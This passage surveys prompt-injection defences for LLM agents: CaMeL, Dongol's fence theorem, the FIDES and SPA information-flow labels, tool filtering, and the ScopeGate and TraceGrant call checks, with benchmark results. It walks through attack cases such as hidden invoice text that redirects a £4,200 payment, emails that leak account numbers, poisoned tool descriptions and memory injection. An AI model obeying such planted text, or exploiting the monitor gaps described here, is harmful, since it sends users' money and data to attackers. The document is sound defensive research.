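In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits the CaMeL researchers with finding this flaw in his design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An instruction planted in the notes makes the quarantined model return a different address, so the assistant sends the document to the attacker.

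A more careful plan removes part of the problem. The two payment steps below differ only in where the account number comes from:

```
pay(account from the invoice, amount from the invoice)
pay(account from the ledger,  amount from the invoice)
```

With the second version, the hidden paragraph cannot introduce a new account as long as suppliers cannot edit the ledger. The assistant still takes the amount from the invoice and uses the name on it to find the ledger entry, so an attacker could inflate a bill or send money to the wrong supplier. If an honest supplier changes banks, the assistant will keep paying the old account until someone updates the ledger. Neither plan-then-execute nor the dual LLM design requires the safer version, so whoever or whatever writes the plan makes the choice.

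### A reference agent that never obeys

An injection can expose data in ways other than stealing it through a planned call, and testing known attacks cannot rule out unknown ones. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead defines what it means for an agent to leak data because of an injection, then proves which defences prevent such leaks.

The classical standard, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's secrets. Useful agents break this rule by design. Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Strangers then receive information that depends on her private calendar, as she intended. Calling the assistant insecure whenever its model obeys an injected instruction would also be too strict, because a stranger who emails "send your calendar" gets only what an ordinary meeting request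 would have gotten them.

Dongol's alternative, relative security, compares the real agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same runtime monitor, the trusted software that allows or denies each tool call, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted content. The definition has two parts:

- A leak is a pair of runs in which the user's secrets differ, the attacker sends the same content both times, and the attacker observes different things.
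- An agent is relatively secure if, for every leak, the reference agent also has a leak between the same two sets of secrets, with the same starting memory and trusted inputs. The attacker may have to send it different content.

The calendar assistant passes this test for the "send your calendar" injection. But if it also holds a password reset code, and an injection makes it add the code to its reply, it fails, because no email could get the code from the reference agent.

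The definition can be too permissive. For example, an agent might accept a guess at a secret number and reply whether it is correct. If an injection makes the agent send the number itself, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because the attacker could have told any two possible numbers apart by guessing one of them. Dongol also gives a stricter version, in which the content sent to the reference agent cannot depend on the secrets, and this agent does not satisfy it.

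### Where the fence must go

In Dongol's simplest example, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent has already looked up her account number and has a tool that fetches web pages. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site with her account number in the URL. If the agent follows the instruction, the attacker's server receives the number.

A fence is a rule in the monitor that prevents this by revoking certain tools when the agent reads untrusted content. Here the monitor revokes the fetch tool when the email arrives, so it denies the injected call. The agent can still write the summary because that doesn't require the fetch tool.

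Dongol's fence theorem generalises the example. If the monitor responds to the first untrusted read by permanently revoking every tool that an injection could call, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The proof relies on denied calls being invisible to the attacker. A run with injected calls therefore looks to the attacker like a run in which the reference agent paused whenever the monitor denied one.

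The theorem holds whichever texts the model obeys, provided each injected instruction is a single tool call. The schedule on which the model obeys must also be fixed in advance, so that it cannot depend on a secret or on the monitor's responses. The theorem assumes that the attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing, and it does not cover what the attacker might learn from the number of messages. For an agent that never finishes, such as one that processes mail all day, the model must also not be able to keep obeying injections forever.

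The deployed system has to meet seven further conditions:

- A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or change its steps.
- The model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which decides on one request at a time.
- Untrusted content reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- A denied request has no effect that the attacker can see.
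- The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps. Displaying a reply must not load an image from the attacker's server, for instance.
- A new session clears everything the model has retained from untrusted content.
- The attacker cannot write to any source the agent trusts, which excludes a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders.

The timing of a restriction matters as much as having one. Dongol compares three plans for an agent that can send messages. Each plan includes a lock, a step that revokes the agent's access to the sending tool for the rest of the run.

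| Plan | Position of the lock | What an injected message could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | After the agent reads the email and then a secret | The secret |
| Middle fence | After the email but before the secret | Private data already in the agent's memory, such as data from an earlier session |
| Early fence | Before the email | Nothing, because the monitor denies the message |

The middle fence protects the secret that the plan is about to read, but it is still unsafe because the model can obey the email as soon as it has read it, and the agent may already hold something worth stealing. Dongol borrowed relative security from research on processors that execute instructions ahead of time, where a barrier just before the leaking instruction is enough. An injection can add its own leaking call at any later point, so the monitor must revoke the tools no later than the first untrusted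 read.

Giving the tools back is also risky. One of Dongol's agents works in a loop and regains its sending tool with each new daily report. An email from the previous round stays in the model's context, and the model follows its instructions once it can send again. The monitor can safely restore the tools only at the start of a new session that carries over no untrusted text. In SpAIware, an attack reported in 2024, a web page or document made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory, which was then loaded into later conversations. Dongol's model of the attack shows that a fence fails if it treats that memory as trusted.

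### What the fence costs and what the proofs omit

A fence works best when the task needs no powerful tools after reading. In one reported attack, an issue on a public GitHub repository made a coding agent publish private data in a pull request, a proposed change that others can see. A fence on pull requests stops the attack in Dongol's model, but it would also stop the agent from proposing a legitimate fix for the issue. The accounts assistant has the same problem because it needs the payment tool after reading the invoice. It could give up its mail tool before opening the inbox so that it couldn't email out the ledger, but a fence that covered payments would stop it from doing its job.

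Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent works under the same monitor and loses the same tools. A monitor that denies every call therefore counts as perfectly secure. A company would have to test separately whether the agent still completes its tasks.

The theory also leaves out harmful actions that leak nothing. Paying the thief's false £4,200 invoice, for example, need not reveal any of the company's secrets. The theory doesn't cover the ordinary agent loop either, in which the model chooses each call after seeing the last result, because such an agent has no plan fixed in advance and therefore no reference agent to compare it with. It also excludes tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

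Within these limits, the mathematics is reliable. Dongol wrote about 31,600 lines of definitions and proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks each logical step. Claude Code helped generate the proofs, but Isabelle checked them all. A real system may still not meet the conditions, for example if its agent has an unmonitored browser or memory that carries over between sessions.

Even under a fence, a corrupted value can cause a leak through a call that the plan itself makes. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan reads a secret and an email from the attacker, then sends the email back to the attacker. The injected instruction is a small program that makes no tool call. It replaces the stored copy of the email with the secret, so the plan sends the attacker the secret instead. Running injected programs in a sandbox that discards whatever they write prevents this.

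The dual LLM design has a similar weakness. If the quarantined model sees both Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, it can copy the notes into a reply that the plan then sends. Trusted software can mark any answer computed from the notes as private and refuse to send it. This protects the notes but also blocks the legitimate reply, because it was computed from the notes too.

Marks that follow only the data can still miss a leak. In another example, the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so either one passes the check. An injection can make the answer depend on the notes, so the attacker learns something about them from the number that arrives. CaMeL's strict mode, which is meant to close this channel, also marks values according to the conditions that led to them. Dongol's proofs do not cover this mode.

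## Tracking where data came from

The marks that Dongol's software puts on private answers are a simple form of information-flow control, which labels each piece of data and keeps the label when a program copies, combines or transforms the data. Trusted software checks the labels to decide whether to allow an action. Dorothy Denning published the mathematical model in 1976. In the accounts assistant, labels could show that an account number came from a stranger's email, even after a quarantined model had extracted it and a controller had stored it under a new name.

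### Labels and how they combine

A label usually has two parts. The integrity part records how far to trust the data's source, and in the simplest scheme its value is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality part records who may read the data, often as a list of people.

Some labels are more restrictive than others. Untrusted is more restrictive than trusted, because software may do less with untrusted data. Removing a name from a list of readers makes it more restrictive. Some labels can't be ranked against each other. For example, if one list has Alice and Bob and another has Alice and a supplier, neither is more restrictive, because each includes someone the other leaves out.

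When a program derives new data z from x and y, z receives the join of their labels, written

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y).

The join is the least restrictive label that keeps the limits on both inputs. The result is therefore untrusted if either input is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both inputs may read it.

Suppose Alice is the clerk, and she and her colleague Bob can both read a ledger entry. The assistant writes a note comparing that entry with a supplier's email.

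| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers | Number of readers |
|---|---|---|---:|
| The supplier's email | Untrusted | Alice, the supplier | 2 |
| The ledger entry | Trusted | Alice, Bob | 2 |
| The note comparing them | Untrusted | Alice | 1 |

Bob is not allowed to read the note because it might reveal the email, and the supplier is not allowed to read it because it might reveal the ledger. The assistant can show the note to Alice but cannot send it to anyone else or base a payment on it.

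Software has to apply the rule broadly to language models, because any token a model reads might affect anything it writes. The safe default is to give each output the join of the labels on everything in the model's context.

### How FIDES works

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that adds labels to the agent loop. It works in four steps:

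1. **Labelling.** Code around each tool labels its results, field by field if necessary, so that an email's date can be trusted while its body is not. The user's request normally starts out trusted and public.
2. **Hiding.** Before adding a result to the conversation, FIDES compares its label with the conversation's. If a field would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can still read the other fields.
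3. **Extracting.** If the next step depends on hidden text, the planning model can have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The planning model specifies the type of answer, such as yes or no. It can also open the variable itself, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label.
4. **Checking.** Before a consequential call, trusted software compares the labels on the call and its arguments with the tool's policy.

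Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES hides the emails from the planning model, and the quarantined model reports whether there is a request. The planning model reads that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

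The yes-or-no answer still comes from untrusted text, so it is labeled as untrusted and as holding only one bit of information. A company can write a policy that lets the assistant act on such an answer. An attacker could make the assistant create an unwanted event, but could not fit a new instruction into the answer. FIDES orders types by how much information they can carry, from yes or no, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text.

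FIDES has two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. The second allows the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it. A company can require both, or let a sending tool run when either is satisfied.

FIDES limits direct copying of secrets, a guarantee called explicit secrecy. It does not cover what an attacker can infer from the agent's choices, such as the order of its tool calls. Costa and colleagues considered a guarantee covering both too restrictive, because it would essentially ban any publicly visible call once the agent had read something secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of agent programs, argues that explicit secrecy is weakest where a program can easily turn data into choices, because those choices can then leak data efficiently. Dongol's plan that sends a 1 or a 0 depending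 on private notes leaks data this way.

### What the tests found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's user tasks and 36 attacker goals. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent running GPT-4o and 21 succeeded against FIDES. These counts reflect the researchers' manual corrections to the benchmark's scoring. With the checks on, no injections succeeded against either agent, so the checks alone were enough to stop these attacks. FIDES hides data in variables so that the agent can keep working under the checks.

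The result of zero successful attacks against FIDES depends on what counts as an attack. With checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successes. The researchers excluded blocked calls that the benchmark had counted as successes, actions the policy permitted and attacks that only changed text. They also labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company would not know in advance which fields attackers will use.

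The checks had a large effect on ordinary work. The table gives the percentage of tasks each GPT-4o agent completed when there was no attack. The last row is the simple average of the four groups.

| AgentDojo tasks | Basic, checks off | Basic, checks on | FIDES, checks off | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
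| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

With GPT-4o, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent when checks were on, but 23.7 points fewer when they were off, because the model used the variables inconsistently. With OpenAI's o1, which is trained to reason before answering, FIDES completed 16 points more with checks on and only 6.3 points fewer with them off.

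Some of the failures were intended. In many banking tasks, the agent has to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment because the instructions came from untrusted text. In another task, the user wanted the password changed if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent changed it after seeing a large amount, without opening the hidden description of the transaction. FIDES allowed this because the agent had relied only on amounts and dates, which were trusted but weak evidence of fraud.

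GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, and newer models do much better. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 in FIDES and in Prudentia, a new agent built on FIDES. Prudentia's model can see the labels and policies, and must explain why it needs a hidden value before opening it. The results below are again percentages of AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack. In the second column, a person may approve any call that the checks would block.

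| Agent with GPT-5 | No approvals | Unlimited approvals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic agent with labels | 43.4 | 72.3 |
| FIDES | 57.1 | 78.9 |
| Prudentia | 72.7 | 80.0 |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks without any approvals as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals. This is good evidence that much of the earlier loss came from models planning badly around the rules. But the test was not an independent check, because the Microsoft group that developed FIDES also ran it, with the same benchmark and policies.

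Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia as a browser agent on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, where it hid visitors' text in variables. No attack diverted it, whereas attacks diverted a basic agent in 14.6 to 61.1 percent of cases, depending on the model and site. The legitimate tasks only involved posting a comment or voting for a post, so the agent never needed to read the hidden text.

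The extra steps also cost money. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost about 0.4 cents with the basic labelled agent, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs.

The choice of policy can matter as much as the choice of model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared FIDES's policy with another policy based on where data came from, using AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent for both. The agent completed 33.2 percent of tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5 percent under the other.

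### The attacker's number is still a number

Suppose the planning model queries the quarantined model for the account number on the false invoice and accepts only eight digits in reply. This limit blocks an instruction to email the ledger, but the eight digits can still be the thief's account number.

FIDES labels this number as untrusted, but the payment tool's policy determines whether the payment goes through. The clerk asked for the payment, so the decision to pay is trusted. A policy that checks only that decision lets the £4,200 go to the thief, while one that also requires a trusted account number blocks the payment. The policies that Costa and colleagues used on AgentDojo did not require trusted arguments, so their result does not show that FIDES would have stopped this theft. Prudentia's tests used the same policies.

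Taking the account number from the ledger instead is safer, but FIDES labels that number untrusted too. The assistant looks up the supplier by the untrusted name on the invoice, and FIDES gives a tool's result the join of the labels on its inputs. The label is correct because whoever wrote the invoice chose which entry the assistant looked up.

The company could solve this by having the quarantined model choose the supplier from a fixed list of approved ones and writing a policy that accepts a choice from that list. An attacker could still inflate the bill or pick the wrong supplier, as with any plan that uses the ledger, so the company would also need to limit how much the assistant can pay.

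### Why labels spread

The join never makes a label less restrictive. If the accounts assistant reads a supplier's email without hiding it, everything the model writes afterwards is untrusted. If it then reads the ledger, only Alice may see the output. An assistant that works through the inbox in one long conversation may soon be unable to make payments or write to anyone except Alice. Security researchers call this buildup of restrictions label creep.

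*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates label creep in groups of agents that pass results to one another. An agent that received sensitive data kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task. The researchers generated random tasks of 20 tool calls and counted the calls that either introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label.

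Labels spread less when agents sent results directly to whichever agent needed them than when they could communicate only through a coordinator. The coordinator picked up labels from the data it relayed and passed them on to other agents. With four sensitive calls among the 20, using a coordinator put about 5 percentage points more calls under a sensitive label. Using more agents, or giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them, also reduced the spread. But more connections mean more to monitor, and even the best network did not prevent label creep. The simulation used no language model and had no way to hide data or relax a label, so its percentages don't predict how a real agent would perform.

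### Hiding, declassifying and endorsing

Hiding data in variables delays the spread, and is enough for tasks the agent can complete without reading the hidden text. For other tasks, someone has to relax a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this: declassification, which permits a specified release of sensitive data, and endorsement, which lets chosen untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose.

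Suppose Alice asks the assistant to send a ledger entry to an outside auditor who is not among the entry's permitted readers. FIDES can allow this if the conversation contains only trusted data, on the assumption that Alice meant to release the entry. If the assistant has already opened a supplier's email, FIDES blocks the same call, because the email might have prompted it. Kolluri and colleagues decided that Prudentia should ask a user to approve individual calls rather than declassify data for general use, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

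Prudentia lets a user endorse data. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. But the user may endorse something they haven't fully seen. If the clerk looks at the false invoice and endorses it, the planning model then reads the white paragraph as trusted, along with the visible text. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of a safe display to future work.

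Software could endorse data instead. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might treat a document as trusted once it has passed a detector for injected instructions, but they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past every detector they tested, which supports the warning.

Narrower labels would reduce the need for exceptions. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies which messages influenced a model's answer and regenerates the answer from those messages alone, so that the new answer carries only their labels.

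### When the agent remembers

An agent that saves data between sessions can lose the labels showing where the data came from. In an example from *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice from a company called Acme and save the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If Monday's labels are gone, the agent still has the account number, but nothing marks it as having come from the invoice.

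*MemLineage* (2026), which proposes labels for stored memories, notes that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. Summaries can also hide where a memory came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a summary may leave out the text that would identify an injection, so a filter that searches for such text would miss the injection.

One solution is to label each memory permanently when the agent saves it. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through memory, describes a defence in which retrieving an untrusted memory makes the whole session untrusted, and the agent cannot use sensitive tools in that session. This blocks the delayed attack, but a single untrusted memory also keeps the agent from using those tools for the user's other tasks in the session. *PerMIT* (2026), a memory system, lets the user endorse a memory. It displays the exact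 stored text and, if the user confirms it, saves a new trusted copy while the original stays untrusted.

SPA combines lasting labels with a complete plan, which a planning model writes for each request before any tool runs. The plan may contain only six kinds of step: retrieve a saved value, call a tool, consult a quarantined model, display something, choose between branches, or repeat steps for each item in a list. Software then works out the label of every value in the plan and rejects the plan if any tool call would break a policy. The model gets only one attempt, because repeated rejections could guide it towards an unsafe plan that passes.

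SPA also labels choices. If a plan branches on a private value, SPA marks every step in both branches as private. It would therefore reject Dongol's plan with the 1 or 0 if the sending tool accepts only public data.

When a run ends, SPA saves each result's value, label and description. Tuesday's planning model sees only the description, which gives the value's format, its purpose and the request that produced it. Monday's planning model wrote the purpose before anything had read the invoice, so the attacker's text could not affect that purpose. The plan can retrieve the account number without showing it to the model, and the number keeps the "untrusted" label it got on Monday.

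Girrens and Wang tested SPA with gpt-5.4-nano on AgentDojo. They also split each task into a conversation of two to five requests, so that later requests depended on saved results. The first column of figures gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the second gives the attack success rate.

| Test | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single requests, labels off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
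| Single requests, labels on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests, labels off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests, labels on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Memory worked well with labels on, and the agent retrieved the right saved result in 89.9 percent of the cases where an earlier request had stored one. It completed fewer tasks mainly because its plans were rejected for passing untrusted data to tools that require trusted data. About 53 percent of single-request runs ended in such a rejection.

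The tests provide little evidence of how much security the labels added, because attacks rarely succeeded even without them. When Girrens and Wang turned labels off and also let the planning model read saved values, only 0.6 percent of attacks succeeded. With labels on, two of the recorded successes in the longer conversations were plans that SPA had rejected. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attacks are a weak test of delayed injections.

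The four successes against single requests are more informative. All occurred with labels off, in one banking task that Costa and colleagues list among those where the agent reads a file and then schedules a transaction. As with the false invoice, a fixed plan did not remove the danger of acting on what the file contained.

SPA can stop such a payment only with a strict rule, because it sets a single minimum level of trust for all of a tool's inputs. If the payment tool requires trusted data, SPA rejects any payment whose amount came from an invoice, even if the clerk typed in the account number. Girrens and Wang suggest that future versions set a separate requirement for each input and allow limited endorsement after an explicit check.

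## Checking each tool call before it runs

SPA applies one trust requirement to a whole tool call, which is too coarse for a payment. The account number determines who gets the money, so it needs a stricter trust requirement than the amount or the reference text. A runtime monitor can instead apply a separate rule to each argument. It can also hide some tools from the agent. Surapani and colleagues treat both measures as parts of least privilege for agents, along with limits on the data a tool returns and on the authority an agent passes to other agents.

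### Which tools the agent can see

Many agents use their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server sends the application a list of its tools with their descriptions, and the application passes the list to the model. An agent connected to several servers may have hundreds of tools.

A company can tell the model in its prompt which tools to use, or remove the others from the model's tool list. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared the two approaches on 200 tasks designed to tempt an agent into using a tool outside its role. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a $5,000 refund. Uppala gave the model between 71 and 182 tools at a time and counted how often it chose a forbidden one.

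For the filtered condition, Uppala built a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the MCP servers. The agent presents a signed token stating its role, and the proxy returns only the tools in categories that role may use. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Restriction | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
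| None stated | 66.0 | 68.5 | 48.5 |
| List of allowed tools in the prompt | 4.0 | 11.5 | 37.0 |
| Tools filtered by the proxy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

As Uppala acknowledges, the zeros follow from the design, because a model cannot select a tool that is missing from its list. The proxy also checks each call when it arrives, in case a compromised model names a tool that isn't on the list. The proxy's median processing time was about 1.5 milliseconds.

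The figures for prompting depend more on the set-up. The models are small or inexpensive, and Uppala forced them to call a tool on every task. In a follow-up, the models could decline to call a tool, and 100 requests were impossible with the allowed tools. When restricted only by the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call on 99 percent of those requests, so the forced choice may explain much of its earlier 11.5 percent. Llama made no call on only 13 percent and Qwen on 35 percent. On 140 legitimate requests, filtering raised Llama's success rate from 77.9 percent with prompting to 82.1 percent, but lowered Qwen's from 60.7 to 48.6 percent.

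*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites this comparison as evidence that limits on agents must be architectural. It attributes the range of 48.5 to 68.5 percent to "prompt-only control", but the models in that condition had no instructions about which tools to avoid. When the prompt did include restrictions, the range was 4.0 to 37.0 percent.

Filtering would not have stopped the false invoice, because Uppala's proxy checks the category of a tool, not the account number in the call.

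### Poisoned tool descriptions

The descriptions of the remaining tools still enter the model's context, where an attacker can use them for prompt injection. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes tool poisoning as hidden instructions in a tool's description or other metadata that change the model's behaviour.

Suppose the accounts assistant uses a currency converter from an outside supplier. The converter's description could tell the model to read the ledger before each conversion and copy it into an argument called "notes". The model would read this instruction before opening any invoices. The description could also tell the model to send the ledger with the company's own mail tool, and then the converter would never have to run. *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls this kind of attack "line jumping".

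Trail of Bits' defence is a wrapper that sits between the MCP server and the model's context and relays the server's messages to the application. *Securing the Tool Layer* describes ShieldMCP, which examines calls and responses as they pass. In tests with five models, ShieldMCP reduced the success rate of tool poisoning from 74 percent to under 9 percent. It relies partly on judging the intent behind a text, so attackers who adapt to it may succeed more often, as they did against the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested.

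Uppala's proxy offers no protection here because it assumes that nobody has tampered with the tool list. Checking each call can still limit the damage, since the ledger must leave through a tool. But the check needs a rule for the argument that carries the ledger, because a rule that restricts only the currency and the amount would let the "notes" through.

### What three toolkits check by default

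In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic searched fixed versions of their public source code for a check that compares a call's argument values with a policy before the tool runs, and blocks the call if they violate it. None of the three performs this check by default.

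LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by the name the model gives, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and then run the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but returning a value from one of these functions does not block the call. They can also add a step that asks a person to approve the call, though neither library includes one by default.

LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then calls it with the model's arguments. If the tool does not exist, LlamaIndex returns a message saying so to the model but records no security event. An operator could therefore miss an early sign that someone had taken over the agent.

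Stripe's toolkit limits the model to a fixed list of actions and to the permissions attached to the company's Stripe key. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer, price or redirect address the model supplies.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a fixed tool call that changed a simulated merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change, and a companion test reproduced the gap in LlamaIndex.

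Mellafe Zuvic does not claim that the audit found vulnerabilities in the usual sense. The audit involved no attacks on live services and did not examine the software on Stripe's own servers, and Mellafe Zuvic requested no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. The toolkits leave this check to the developer, and the audit gives no figure for how many add it. The check matters because many models request unauthorised actions, as Mellafe Zuvic's test of 27 models found.

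### The £4,200 payment under ScopeGate

ScopeGate is Mellafe Zuvic's design for the missing check. It is conventional code that receives each proposed call and returns "allow" or "deny", using a policy that the operator wrote. For the accounts assistant, the policy might contain this entry:

```
pay_supplier
  account:          one of the approved supplier accounts
  amount:           no more than £5,000
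  idempotency key:  required
```

The model proposes to pay £4,200 to the account number in the hidden paragraph, and ScopeGate goes through its stages in order:

1. **Scope.** ScopeGate looks for the tool in the policy. It finds `pay_supplier` and continues. It would deny a call to any tool the policy does not list, including a misspelt name.
2. **Allowed values.** ScopeGate compares the account number with the approved accounts. The attacker's number is not among them, so ScopeGate denies the call and the payment tool never runs.
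3. **Amount ceiling.** If the model had used the supplier's real account, ScopeGate would next have checked that the amount was an ordinary number between zero and £5,000.
4. **Idempotency key.** This is an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. ScopeGate requires trusted software, not the model, to have supplied one.
5. **Default denial.** ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every stage. If an error occurs at any point, it denies the call.

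The attack fails at the second stage, however persuasive the invoice was. Some fraud would still get through, such as an inflated bill below the ceiling or a payment to the wrong approved supplier. The published algorithm checks each call separately and keeps no running total, so two payments of £4,000 would both pass. The fourth stage checks only that a key is present. If the application generated a new key each time the model repeated a payment, the payment service could not detect the duplicate.

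Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed attempts to evade it, including look-alike characters, invisible spaces, altered tool names, values of the wrong type and unusual amounts. ScopeGate allowed none of them. In a separate run, the model GLM-5.2 acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and saw the reason for each denial. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorised calls and allowed its two legitimate ones. The other nine attempts were malformed. These tests cover one author's list of tricks and one attacker limited to 40 rounds.

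There is less evidence about how the checks affect ordinary work. ScopeGate denied none of ten legitimate calls by two inexpensive models, but even a system that wrongly denies one call in ten would often deny none in a sample that small. A real company's suppliers also change over time.

The fixed attempts did expose a bug in an earlier prototype. Computers represent the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero, with a special value called "not a number". Any test of whether this value is greater or less than another number returns false. The two rules below therefore treat it differently:

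```
earlier:  deny if amount > ceiling
current:  allow only if amount is finite and 0 ≤ amount ≤ ceiling
```

The earlier rule let the call pass because "not a number" was not greater than the ceiling. The current rule denies the call because the value is not finite. Deterministic code gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

### Requiring evidence for a payee

A list of approved values works when the company knows the values in advance, but the agent often has to find them during the task. For example, a user might ask it to send a report to whoever leads a project, and the agent can find that person's address only in a shared workspace that outsiders may be able to edit.

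*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for such tasks. It distinguishes arguments that carry authority, such as a payee, an amount or a file path, from content such as the text of a message. Before the agent reads anything, the system specifies the kind of evidence that each argument carrying authority must have.

A model first turns the user's request into what Liao and colleagues call a contract. The contract specifies which actions the agent may take, which steps it must complete, where each important value may come from, and how to confirm that an action succeeded. Conventional code checks that the contract is complete and consistent, for example that every payee has a permitted source. The model receives only the user's request and tool descriptions from a fixed list, so a tool added or changed later cannot affect the contract.

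TraceGrant records a result as evidence only if it came from the specified tool and query and has the right type. When the agent proposes an action, TraceGrant traces each important value back to the user's request or to recorded evidence. If the action fits the contract but a value lacks support, TraceGrant reports what is missing so the agent can look for it. If the action fits and every important value has support, TraceGrant issues a permit for one call with exactly those arguments, then checks the tool's result before counting the step as done.

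Liao and colleagues compared TraceGrant with earlier defences on AgentDojo, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model. One of these defences, Progent, checks tool calls against rules that a model writes. The figures are percentages.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 85.3 | 73.1 | 9.6 |
| Progent | 73.6 | 60.6 | 1.5 |
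| CaMeL | 75.3 | 76.4 | 1.5 |
| FIDES | 56.9 | 53.3 | 0.4 |
| TraceGrant | 80.7 | 77.3 | 0.0 |

TraceGrant also stopped all 400 attacks in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where 85 percent succeeded without a defence. It added about seven seconds to the average AgentDojo task, which took 23 seconds without it.

The zero rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence of which parts of TraceGrant are necessary, since the rate stayed at zero when the researchers removed the contract. In a more direct test, they bypassed the model and submitted 82 unauthorised calls to the checking software. TraceGrant rejected all of them. With the same contract but no checks on individual calls, the software let 88.6 percent through.

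Liao and colleagues then wrote 100 attacks with full knowledge of the defence, and two succeeded. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file where the attacker had replaced the account number and amount. The contract named the file as the source of both values, so TraceGrant accepted them and issued a permit. As with the false invoice, TraceGrant can verify that the account number came from the file, but not that the supplier wrote it.

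In the other, the user asked the agent to adjust a rent payment according to a landlord's notice, to which the attacker had added a new account number. The tool for changing a scheduled payment has an optional argument for the recipient, and the contract had no rule for that argument. The agent set the recipient to the attacker's account, and TraceGrant allowed the change.

TraceGrant explicitly denied a call in only 12 of the 98 failed attacks. In 47, the agent never reached the dangerous tool, partly because of how the model happened to respond, and in 39 the agent used the tool within the limits of the task. To prevent the two attacks that succeeded, Liao and colleagues suggest authenticating individual fields, comparing sources or asking the user about critical changes, and requiring evidence for optional arguments too. Comparing the false invoice with the ledger would catch it.

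### Who writes the policy

An operator must write ScopeGate's rules. A general assistant may handle a different task every few minutes, and a policy broad enough for every task would permit most attacks. Several designs therefore derive a narrower policy from each task.

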